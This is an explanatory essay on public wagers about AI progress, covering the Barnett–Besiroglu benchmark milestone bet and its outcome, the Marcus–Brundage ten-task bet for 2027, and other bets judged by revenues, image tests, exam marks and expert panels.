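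The milestones weren't independent, though. MMLU, MATH, APPS and the olympiad are all written exams, so one better language model could raise the scores on all four. Meeting two of them would show less breadth than meeting one of them and the dishwasher milestone. A rule requiring at least one physical-world milestone would have tested general ability better and been much harder to meet.

Uneven progress was another problem. One commenter imagined an AI on the verge of AGI scoring 99%, 40%, 98% and 80% on four parts of a test. Such an AI would fail any milestone that, like the MMLU one, required a high score on every part.

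### Could the milestones fall without danger, or danger come without the milestones?

Some readers objected that the bet didn't contradict the post. To profit on average from the 2030 version, Helm-Burger needed the chance of two milestones being met to be above 75%, but the post had put the chance of danger at only a little over 30%. Suppose someone puts the chance of danger at exactly 30% and is sure that two milestones would be met if danger were coming. That person should take the bet only if there is also at least a 64% chance of two milestones being met when danger isn't coming, because 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.64 is about 0.75.

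Barnett answered that the milestones fell so far short of AGI that anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. He also pointed to the even odds for 2026, which suited people who expected fast progress. But the calculation shows that someone could believe the post and still sensibly turn down the 2030 bet.

The return was also poor. Helm-Burger stood to make 33% on his stake over nearly eight years, and one commenter expected an index fund to do better. The money would be worth little to him if the danger was real. Barnett and Besiroglu offered a series of two-year contracts as a shorter alternative.

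Another reader thought an AI could become dictator of every country while still unable to wash dishes. Barnett said he would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI could be imminent while AI still couldn't drive well, put away dishes or solve mathematical word problems. The fire-alarm post's author thought this could happen if an AI became extremely good at writing software while understanding the physical world little better than the systems of 2022 did. In that case, the author expected AI to reach the MMLU and APPS milestones, and possibly the two in mathematics, but driving and handling objects depend on understanding the physical world.

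Others complained that Barnett and Besiroglu had accepted short timelines without noticing. These critics argued that anyone who saw a substantial chance of an olympiad gold and a 90% score on MATH by 2026 already expected AGI fairly soon. Barnett replied that AI had been doing well on benchmarks since 2012, and that researchers had responded each time by making a harder one. He saw a "huge gap" between good scores and an AI that reshapes the economy. He thought there was more than a 50% chance he would lose the 2030 bet, but took it because the odds were favorable. At a 50% chance of losing, he and Besiroglu would still have made an average profit of $500.

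One commenter wanted a milestone closer to the danger, such as an AI company using AI to write its essential algorithms. That milestone would have tested the fear that AI would speed up its own development, but the two sides would have had to agree on what "essential" meant.

### Barnett's retrospective of November 2022

Barnett began to doubt the bet that summer, when Google's Minerva solved half of the MATH problems. He downloaded the dataset, which he had known mainly from descriptions and selected examples, and found that many of the problems were routine. The earlier record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, an old and fairly small model. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, mostly because he now thought MATH was easy, rather than because he thought language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. An opponent offered to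 replace MATH with something harder and bet again at the same odds, but Barnett declined.

In November he went through all seven milestones and found poor reasoning behind almost every one. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he wrote that his timelines "were simply too long" and that he hadn't realised that "extrapolating past trends reveals that we are expected to lose" unless progress slowed a lot.

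He was surprised that so few people had taken the bet. One reader wondered whether people who talked about short timelines really believed in them. Barnett thought most people hadn't looked closely enough at the benchmarks to see how weak some of them were, and said he hadn't either.

He also revised his wider forecast in *Updating my AI timelines*, published that December. He gave 2047 as his median date for transformative AI, which he defined as world output growing by more than 30% in a year, or something equally significant. He had previously expected a transformation on that scale around 2070. He had concluded from ChatGPT that long chains of reasoning were less of an obstacle than he had thought, and he now expected regulation to delay transformative AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20.

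### Conceding before the bet was lost

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and paid his share. Besiroglu didn't concede until 23 December. Neither had lost yet, and AI hadn't clearly met any of the milestones by either date. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but Barnett doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. The best scores on MATH were still below 90%.

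Barnett conceded partly because he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early. He also thought that if he won, it would probably be on a technicality. One of the winners accepted the money on the understanding that he might return it if Barnett unexpectedly turned out to be right.

They didn't. Here is how the milestones stood when the 2026 deadline arrived, beside what Barnett had written about them:

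| Milestone | Barnett in November 2022 | On 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | On course to pass 90% within a few years | Average above 90%, but probably not above 80% in every subject |
| MATH | About 80% of problems need only routine methods | Met by September 2024 |
| APPS | Incorrect programs can pass its tests | No known qualifying score |
| Olympiad gold | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty | Met in July 2025 |
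| Training run | Easily met if the trend continues | Probably not met |
| Household robot | "Fundamentally right" to doubt it | Not met |
| Tesla | 100,000 miles is not very far | Not met |

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the model o1 scored 94.8% on MATH. *HARP* (2024), which introduced a harder mathematics benchmark, notes that this score comes from a 500-problem subset. Sampling error on 500 problems is about two percentage points either way, so o1 would almost certainly have scored above 90% on the full test too. An opponent could still have argued that the model had seen some of the questions in training, since researchers had found signs of this in other models.

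The olympiad gold was harder to dispute, because the 2025 problems were new. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also tested Google's gold-medal model on a set of difficult proof problems, some written for the test. Human experts gave its proofs 61.1% on the problems written for the test. No model from another company reached 25% on the whole set.

Tomás B. would therefore have won under the original terms about five months before the deadline, but only narrowly, because the gold came in a year with unusually easy problems. Without it, Barnett and Besiroglu might have won under the literal wording of the 2026 bet, even though AI had improved enormously.

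#### Where the wording misfired

The MMLU milestone turned out to be almost impossible to meet as written, although Barnett had criticised it for being too easy. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked 100 questions in each subject and found errors in 57% of the virology questions. The official answer was wrong in about a third of the virology questions. A model that knew every correct answer would therefore lose about a third of the marks, and could pass 80% only by repeating the benchmark's mistakes. Leading models scored about 60% on the full virology sample but around 90% on the questions without errors.

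APPS became less popular, and by 2025 developers were publishing results on other tests. OpenAI, for example, reported that o1 did better than 89% of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a survey of published results, lists a score of only 23.3% on APPS's competition-level problems, for a system based on GPT-4. A 2025 model might well have passed the APPS threshold, but the bet required a public document with the score.

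The retrospective has a mistake in its discussion of the training-run milestone, which overlooks that chips were getting cheaper. Barnett noted that the computing used in the largest runs had been doubling every six months, a rate that would make it grow 128-fold in three and a half years. He thought this would easily lose him the milestone. Epoch AI found that the cost of the largest runs had grown more slowly, at 2.4-fold a year, or only about 21-fold over the same period.

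Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million, assuming each chip rented for about $2 an hour. At more than about $4 an hour, the same run would have passed $1 billion before adjusting for inflation. The bet set the price at the lowest rate among three big cloud companies, so an opponent might have been able to argue that the run met the cost threshold. Grok 4 fell far short of the other threshold. Its training took an estimated 246 million chip-hours, which comes to roughly 10²⁷ operations even with every chip running at full speed, and the bet required 1,000 times as many.

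It also mattered that the bet counted only a single training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final runs for the models it released. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, in which the most expensive run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

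Tesla never published the error rates that its milestone required. One reader asked in 2022 why only Tesla counted, when the breakthrough might come from Waymo. Waymo's cars were carrying passengers without drivers by 2025, but this didn't affect the bet.

Having several milestones made up for some of this. One depended on a faulty answer key and another on a benchmark that developers had stopped using. A bet on MMLU alone would have gone to the sceptics, but the full bet still gave a sensible result because it had five other milestones.

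### How much the loss says about danger

The loss is good evidence that Barnett and Besiroglu had underestimated progress on exams. The scores are better evidence, since the best MATH score rose from 6.9% to 94.8% in about three and a half years. Others had been more sceptical. A commenter who worked with robots had predicted that all four written exams would still be unbeaten in 2030. Another person had expected all seven milestones to be met by 2024, but the robot and car milestones were not.

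One reader told Barnett that he should now accept the original claim and expect AGI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed, saying that his forecast depended on what AGI meant. If it meant scoring very highly on college exams, his median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025. But his median date for AI that radically transforms human life was still 2047, down from about 2070, because regulation, war and other setbacks could delay the effects of impressive software.

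How far the loss should move anyone depends on how likely the milestones were without the danger. Take again the person who gave danger 30% and was sure that two milestones would fall if it was coming:

- If the milestones had a 20% chance of falling anyway, their fall raises the probability of danger to 68%.
- At 64%, the lowest figure at which that person should have taken the 2030 bet, it rises to 40%.
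- At 90%, it rises only to 32%.

Barnett could reasonably choose a high figure, because he had said in April 2022, before any of the results, that the milestones would be reached well before AGI. His opponents had less reason to be relieved, because he also wrote in December 2022 that AI could be dangerous well before it transformed the economy.

The bet would have been much more informative if he had won. Fewer than two milestones by 2030 would have refuted the fire-alarm post's claim for anyone sure that the milestones had to come before the danger. The opposite result could only weakly support the claim. The post's seven years run until April 2029, and it gives no criteria for recognising "extremely dangerous levels of capability".

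## Marcus and Brundage: a list of tasks for AI by the end of 2027

Barnett and Besiroglu bet mostly on test scores. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI methods, preferred tasks that anyone would recognise, such as following the plot of a film. He first offered a list of them as a challenge to Elon Musk, who did not accept. He later bet on a longer list with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher.

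### The offer to Musk

On 30 May 2022 Musk tweeted that he expected AGI by 2029. The next day Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
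- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the tasks. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake, others joined in, and within a week the offer had grown to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on the foundation's website.

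In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) argued that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his pronouncements were "off-the-cuff hunches". But his silence is poor evidence of what he believed, because he had little reason to reply whether he was confident or not. If he thought he had a 90% chance of winning, his expected gain was 0.9 × $500,000 − 0.1 × $500,000 = $400,000, payable seven years later, and he was already worth more than $200 billion. He may also have meant something different by AGI.

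The offer is better evidence about Marcus. He offered even odds, so he presumably put the chance of AI doing three of the tasks below 50%. But until someone accepted, he could lose nothing and could still change the terms, as he did in June 2024 when he added that a single system had to do all three tasks. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* lists a related forecast of 96% that AI will manage more than two of the five before 2030. Musk did not respond to the offer. If he had accepted and that forecast is right, Marcus and his backers would lose half a million dollars.

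In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it wouldn't be, and an investor raised the offer to $10 million. Musk again did not answer. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus admitted that he would not have taken the bet in Musk's place, because Musk would lose if the best humans could do even one intellectual task that AI couldn't.

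### The terms Brundage accepted

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there, most recently as senior adviser on preparing for AGI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December, he and Marcus announced a bet on how many of ten tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Brundage wins if it can do at least eight.

| Task | Level | Marcus's earlier list |
|---|---|---|
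| Follow an unseen mainstream film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about it | Ordinary adult | 2022 and 2024 |
| Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | 2022 |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of *New York Times* length and quality, without obvious invented facts | Ordinary adult | 2024 |
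| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | 2024 |
| Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Expert | 2024 |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary-language description or by talking to a non-expert, without just joining existing libraries together | Expert | 2022 |
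| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | The most proficient humans | 2024 |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human involvement | The most proficient humans | 2024 |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement | The most proficient humans | 2024 |
| Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check | The most proficient humans | 2022 |

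Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking because they did not want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Each has also promised to donate his own sum whatever happens, so the winner decides where all $22,000 goes.

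A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide, and may consult anyone and take months to do so. The judges will assess whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can therefore count even if no company has attempted it. This avoids a weakness of the 2022 bet, in which a capable model could miss a milestone because nobody had published its score. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

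The mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the proof task, and Marcus and Brundage made it easier. The AI now has to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on theorems and definitions that are in computer-checked libraries or can be traced back to those libraries with a limited amount of extra reading. In the announcement, Marcus and Brundage left that limit to be settled later.

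Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. But the list requires more than general intelligence, because it combines responses to two different claims by Musk. The 2022 tasks were about AGI, while the prize-level tasks come from the 2024 essay, a response to his claim that AI would surpass every individual human. One reader of the announcement thought the prize-level tasks verged on superintelligence and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

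### What odds of 10 to 1 reveal

Let p be the probability that AI manages at least eight tasks. Brundage stands to gain $2,000 and to lose $20,000, so he breaks even when

2,000p = 20,000(1 − p), or p = 10/11, about 91%.

If the ten tasks were independent and equally likely, each would need about an 89% chance to bring his overall chance to that level. They aren't, so this is only a rough guide, but 89% is very high for a list that includes Nobel-calibre discoveries. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, which implies an expected loss of 0.83 × $20,000 − 0.17 × $2,000 = $16,260.

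The promise to donate anyway makes the bet much cheaper for Brundage. Suppose he thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does 80% as much good as a dollar given to his own. Losing then costs him the equivalent of $4,000, and winning gains him $400. The break-even probability is still 91%, but with a 17% chance of winning, his expected loss falls to about $3,250. He might reasonably pay that to put his views on record. The announcement describes the bet as a trackable test of what he had already said and attributes the odds to his "strong confidence".

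The odds are almost no evidence of what Marcus believes, because anyone who gives Brundage less than a 91% chance of winning should want Marcus's side of the bet. Marcus could have put that chance at 5% or 85%. The announcement includes a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

How much a win for Marcus would support his view depends on the probability he gave to Brundage winning. If Brundage's probability of winning was 91% by his own estimate and 10% by Marcus's, a win for Marcus would favour Marcus's view by 0.90 to 0.09, or 10 to 1. That is as much evidence as Yudkowsky could have expected from about 67 bets like the one on the olympiad. But if Marcus's estimate was 80%, the same result would favour his view by only about 2 to 1.

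Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, agreed with Besiroglu that Brundage had "let Gary off too easily", in a passage reproduced in Scene Wiki's *Miles Brundage*. Alexander wrote that Marcus's public statements made modern AI sound like mostly hype, but the bet was about Nobel-calibre discoveries. He worried that AI might make one in 2026, fall slightly short of a Pulitzer-calibre book, and leave Marcus claiming victory. But Brundage can still win if AI fails at both the books and the screenplays, as long as it does everything else.

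### The ten tasks in late 2026

On 2 September, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved, out of the ten, "still looks to be approximately zero". He was responding to Musk's new forecast that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. He had offered another $1 million bet but had received no reply. All ten tasks are digital, so if Musk's forecast is right, Brundage should win.

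**Mathematical proofs.** This is the task AI can most clearly do. The Riemann hypothesis proof in November came with 17.4 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*), about eight times as much as the entire mathlib library. The Lean and mathlib communities have verified the proof (Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

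Converting an ordinary paper should be much easier, but the bet allows no failures. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers has only a 36% chance of converting all 20. A 50% chance requires a success rate of nearly 97%. A Manifold market on the 2022 version of this task replaced "arbitrary proofs" with three-quarters of the proofs posted that year on the main website for new mathematics papers.

**Long programs.** Length is no longer much of an obstacle. Clark (2026) reported in July, in *Import AI 466*, that AI systems were completing week-long programming tasks. The difficulty is the requirement that the code be "bug-free". A computer can certify a proof because the theorem is stated exactly, but a non-expert's description of a program leaves much unsaid, and testing cannot rule out every error. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* drops the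 condition because its creator considered it silly and untestable. The judges will have to decide how many bugs a careful human team would be allowed.

**Films and novels.** In a 2025 discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Marcus said that AI had "of course not" met his 2014 challenge to understand films and television. One commenter thought that any leading model could answer questions about most programmes from a transcript. Another pointed out that a model could repeat what fans had written online about a famous series while missing what the actors conveyed without words. To prevent that kind of repetition, the bet specifies new novels and unseen films. The novel task looks easier, and Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would manage it before 2030. The film task includes knowing when to laugh, which is partly a matter of taste.

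**Obituaries and legal briefs.** AI already writes fluently, so these tasks depend mainly on whether it invents things. Systems in use still do. *The real reason Trump is standing behind AI* (Marcus, 2026) cited a September report that the US military had scrambled to intercept a Chinese ship because of a hallucination in an AI-assisted intelligence report. But the bet is about what is feasible for $1 million of computing, which is enough to check every citation many times. The terms don't specify how many briefs the judges should read. If 1% of a system's briefs contained an invented case, it would still have about a 37% chance of writing 100 briefs in a row without one.

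**New video games.** Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI could not master a complex board game designed to test whether it learns from experience. This counts against Brundage, though the bet only requires AI to learn the basics of a game and solve some puzzles, and newer models may already do better.

**Prize-level writing.** These two tasks look the furthest from being met. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year review of one person's forecasts, considered whether AI could turn a one-paragraph request into an original text adventure or visual novel as good as admired examples. Two AI models helped with the grading and agreed that this was "pretty clearly not met yet". A Pulitzer-calibre book is probably a higher standard. It is also a matter of taste, because the AI only has to deserve the prize in the judges' opinion, not win it. The Pulitzer board could not agree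 on a novel in 2012 and gave no fiction prize.

**Scientific discovery.** Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, gave reasons that would disqualify the Riemann proof, an obvious candidate for this task. Alpöge guided the AI over several months, while the bet allows little or no human involvement. The proof is 250,000 pages long, and Marcus had not heard of any new technique or concept in it, so it may not be "paradigm-shifting" either. The judges would also have to decide whether mathematics counts as science, because there is no Nobel Prize for it.

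Marcus's count of approximately zero was therefore too low, at least by November, but Brundage is still far from certain to reach eight. Even if the judges give him the proofs and all six of the ordinary and expert tasks, he has only seven. He would then need one of the three prize-level tasks, and discovery looks the most likely because AI is improving quickly at research.

### Does the list test Marcus's theory?

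In the discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Marcus said his main claim in 2022 was that "pure scaling of training data" would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. He has long argued that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, is useful, but that AI also needs other techniques, such as symbolic systems that follow explicit rules.

The bet covers what AI can do by any method, so Marcus could lose it to the kind of combined system he recommends. If AI passes the proof task by using Lean, for example, he can point out that Lean is a symbolic system, as he did after the Riemann proof. He could also win without any support for his theory, because AI might understand everything it reads and still, like nearly all humans, be unable to write a Pulitzer-calibre novel.

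Marcus had earlier proposed a bet closer to his theory. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* quotes his 2022 offer to bet Alexander that, within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected them to find those failures. Marcus and Alexander disagreed about whether such failures revealed a missing ability or would disappear as models improved, which counting failures in one model could not settle.

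Critics say Marcus's examples keep going out of date. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* reports that OpenAI's o1 answered Marcus's questions about US states without any of the mistakes he had reported from a weaker, free model. Marcus generally answers that companies can train on well-known examples, so these are a poor test of broad ability. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten responded by slightly changing two picture requests that had defeated earlier systems, including a horse riding a cowboy, and got good results. That makes memorised answers a less likely explanation, though two pictures can't show that a system is reliable.

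Since the Riemann proof, the argument has shifted to how far AI's success in mathematics will spread to other fields. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, an amazing result that did not generalise to much else. He thinks the method worked because a computer can check a proof, and such checks are hard to arrange in most other fields. Yudkowsky also expects the methods to generalise to whatever people can definitely test, but he warned, in a comment that Mowshowitz quoted, that this includes making AI "better at making AI".

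On Marcus's account, AI should do much better on proofs and legal citations, which a computer can check, than on knowing when to laugh or writing a great screenplay. The final score out of ten won't show which tasks AI completed, so the judges' verdicts on the separate tasks will be better evidence about his theory than who wins the bet.

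## Five wagers and five ways of deciding who won

Marcus and Brundage plan to have a panel of judges decide the results of their ten tasks. Other bets on AI have relied on company revenues, a long set of written rules, or the honesty of the person who stands to lose. Each method makes a different tradeoff between a result that anyone can check and one that reflects what the bettors disagree about.

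| Bettors | Subject | Who or what decides | Stakes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remmelt Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch | A crash in the AI market | Revenues of three companies | Ellen's $5,000 against $25,000 | End of 2026 |
| Scott Alexander and Vitor | Image generators drawing five scenes | The bettors, or a named outsider if they disagree | $100 each | 1 June 2025 |
| Bryan Caplan and Matthew Barnett | AI getting As on Caplan's economics exams | Caplan, with an appeal to another economist | $500 each | 30 January 2029 |
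| Daniel Litt and Tamay Besiroglu | AI writing first-rate mathematics papers | Litt | 3 to 1 in Besiroglu's favour | March 2030 |
| Mitch Kapor and Ray Kurzweil | A computer passing the Turing test | Three judges under written rules | $10,000 each | End of 2029 |

### Revenues as a measure of a crash

Remmelt Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch both expected AI to develop more gradually than people who forecast AGI by 2027 did. But Ellen thought AI companies were spending too much on data centres for increasingly interchangeable products, and that a crash by 2029 was likely. Abramovitch, an experienced trader, thought customers would keep paying as the products improved.

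They agreed that Ellen would win if at least two of these things happened:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

At these stakes, the bet is fair if Ellen has a one in six chance of winning. Ellen put his chance at roughly 25%, and Abramovitch put it at about 4%. By their own estimates, Ellen expected to gain 0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000 = $2,500, and Abramovitch expected to gain 0.96 × $5,000 − 0.04 × $25,000 = $3,800.

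With a few weeks left, Abramovitch is almost certain to win. Anthropic said that its revenue had reached a rate of more than $5 billion a year by August 2025, up from about $1 billion at the start of the year. At the August rate, it would pass the $400 million annual threshold in a month, so Ellen almost certainly needs both of the other conditions to be met. OpenAI took in about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $51 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, six times the Nvidia threshold.

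OpenAI and Anthropic were private when the bet began and did not have to publish accounts, so their revenues were harder to verify than Nvidia's. The margins are so wide that this does not affect the result.

Ellen and Abramovitch admitted that a crash was hard to define, because many possible measures "face confounding factors that don't constitute a crash". They chose three prominent companies whose revenues they thought people could verify. But Ellen thought a crash would most plausibly hit investment while subscription income mostly held up. In that case he would be right about the crash but could still lose the bet. Even Nvidia's data-centre sales could have halved from their mid-2025 level of about $41 billion a quarter without coming near $8.5 billion.

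The thresholds could also have been met without a crash. Abramovitch's 4% mostly covered unusual events, such as a company collapsing because of fraud or internal turmoil. His win will therefore show that revenues did not collapse by 2026, which is a much narrower claim than the one the two men disagreed about. It will provide very little evidence about whether investors will lose their money by 2029.

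### A llama with a bell on its tail

No company publishes a figure for whether a picture matches its description. In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when the user wanted the lipstick on the fox, it tended to put it on the astronaut. It lacked what researchers call compositionality, the ability to combine parts as a description specifies.

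Scott Alexander expected a slightly better language model to solve most of these problems. Vitor, a commenter on his blog, thought they came from the lack of "an actual internal world model" and would be about as hard to solve as AI itself. They bet $100 each on five scenes:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
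- a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

Alexander would choose the best image generator available on 1 June 2025 and produce ten pictures of each scene. He would win if, for at least three scenes, one of the ten was correct "in every particular". If he and Vitor disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would decide.

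Three months later, Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen had got the cat, llama and basketball scenes right, though he had replaced the people with robots because Imagen would not draw people. Another Google model, Parti, had got two scenes right and a third only in its eleventh picture, when the terms allowed ten.

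Readers disputed both the pictures and the use of robots. Some commenters on Astral Codex Ten argued that replacing the man with a robot had made the cat scene easier. Pictures of men in top hats are common, so a model may wrongly put the hat on the man, but pictures of robots in top hats are rare. The farmer scene may have become harder because few pictures show robots farming.

Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, then asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture. The raters split five to five on the llama, because some thought the object near its tail was a globe. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. The company concluded that only one scene clearly met the terms and that the bet should stay open. Alexander withdrew his claim.

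The count changed as the models improved:

| Date | Model | Scenes right | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI's raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Edwin Chen of Surge AI and his team |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander, unofficially |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, and Gwern agreed that he had won |

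Chen had no role in the original terms, but forecasters began to treat him as the judge. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would succeed in 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". Forecasters gave this a 90% chance, but it didn't happen. They had to predict both how good the pictures would be and how strict Chen would be. When Alexander later wanted a ruling on Imagen 3, he couldn't reach Chen and decided to wait for the deadline.

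Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern accepted the basketball as red after allowing for the picture's yellow tint. Vitor conceded, but he objected that Alexander had adjusted the terms, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and claimed it again without consulting him. Alexander agreed in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* that this was bad behaviour and apologised. The bet had a good procedure from the start, and most of the trouble came from Alexander announcing the result before he had used it.

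In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had strong grounds for saying he had won the specific bet, but not for implying that AI had mastered compositionality. The original terms were generous. A model that gets each scene right in only one picture out of ten has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of at least one correct picture among ten, and therefore about a 77% chance of succeeding on three or more of the five scenes, which was enough to win.

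GPT-4o did far better than that, so the generous terms don't explain Alexander's win. Marcus also suspected that the five descriptions had entered the training data. Alexander answered that the model succeeded on new descriptions of similar difficulty. It still failed when he asked for a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a headline, a raven and a key in one picture. He saw this as a limit on how many details the model could handle at once. Marcus could see it as the same old problem in a more difficult picture, and none of the bet's scenes could distinguish the two explanations.

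### The sceptic who marked the exams

Caplan and Barnett chose a judge with an interest in the result. ChatGPT had received a D on Caplan's autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics. Caplan thought at least 95% of new technologies fell far short of their hype, and saw little reason to treat AI as an exception. Barnett took the optimistic side, although he had bet against rapid progress on benchmarks nine months earlier.

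*AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023) gives the terms of a bet between Caplan and Barnett. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice and mark its answers as he would a student's. The AI gets one attempt at each exam. If it earns an A or A− on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500, and otherwise Barnett owes Caplan $500. Barnett paid his stake in advance.

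Barnett can appeal to Alex Tabarrok, Caplan's colleague at George Mason University, or to another economist both men accept. The judge can throw out a flawed or unfairly marked exam and replace it with the most recent earlier one, but cannot raise a mark. If the judge throws out more than four exams, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his money back.

About three months later, a reader gave GPT-4 the exam that ChatGPT had done badly on. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, the economist Caplan reports that he gave it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. An A required 60. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He had expected perhaps a C that year and a B in three years.

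Caplan first suspected that the exam was in the model's training data, so he gave GPT-4 the midterm for a new course with no earlier exams. He reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, and he called it "the real deal".

These results persuaded Caplan nearly six years before the deadline, but they did not meet the terms, which required six exams. After the first A, he said he wasn't conceding because he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That estimate is about right if the AI had a 90% chance of an A on each exam, because it would then have an 89% chance of at least five As, leaving Caplan an 11% chance of winning. He also noted that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would repay if he lost. Barnett's advance payment had removed any risk that Barnett would default, but it gave Caplan a small reason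 to delay conceding. The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023) presented the exam results as a threat to Caplan's perfect record.

Caplan's marks were believable partly because they counted against his own side of the bet. As a sceptic, he had no obvious reason to be too generous when he gave AI an A, whereas Barnett would have had good reason to distrust a B from him. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett marked the first exam himself, trying to be as strict as Caplan. He also gave it an A, though not by a huge margin, and wasn't yet sure that GPT-4 could win the bet.

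The individual marks were more debatable. On the second exam, Caplan took five points off an answer about a universal basic income, partly because it didn't say that the real purpose of an experiment, in his view, was to convince supporters that the policy was misguided. One reader thought he was simply penalising the AI for disagreeing with his politics. An appeal would have been useful if the total had been close to the boundary.

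Another reader questioned whether exam results meant anything, because an AI can do well in school without being able to do a job. Caplan could not easily dismiss this, because he had written a book arguing that much of education does little to teach job skills. He and Barnett had agreed on a marking scale, a deadline and a way to appeal. But the bet measured how well AI could answer Caplan's questions, and their original disagreement was about whether AI would be as important as its supporters claimed.

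### Mathematics good enough for the *Annals*

Even when a computer can check that a proof is correct, mathematicians have to judge whether the result is any good. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, agreed to make that judgment in a bet against Tamay Besiroglu. Besiroglu and Barnett had bet against short timelines in 2022, but both had since changed sides.

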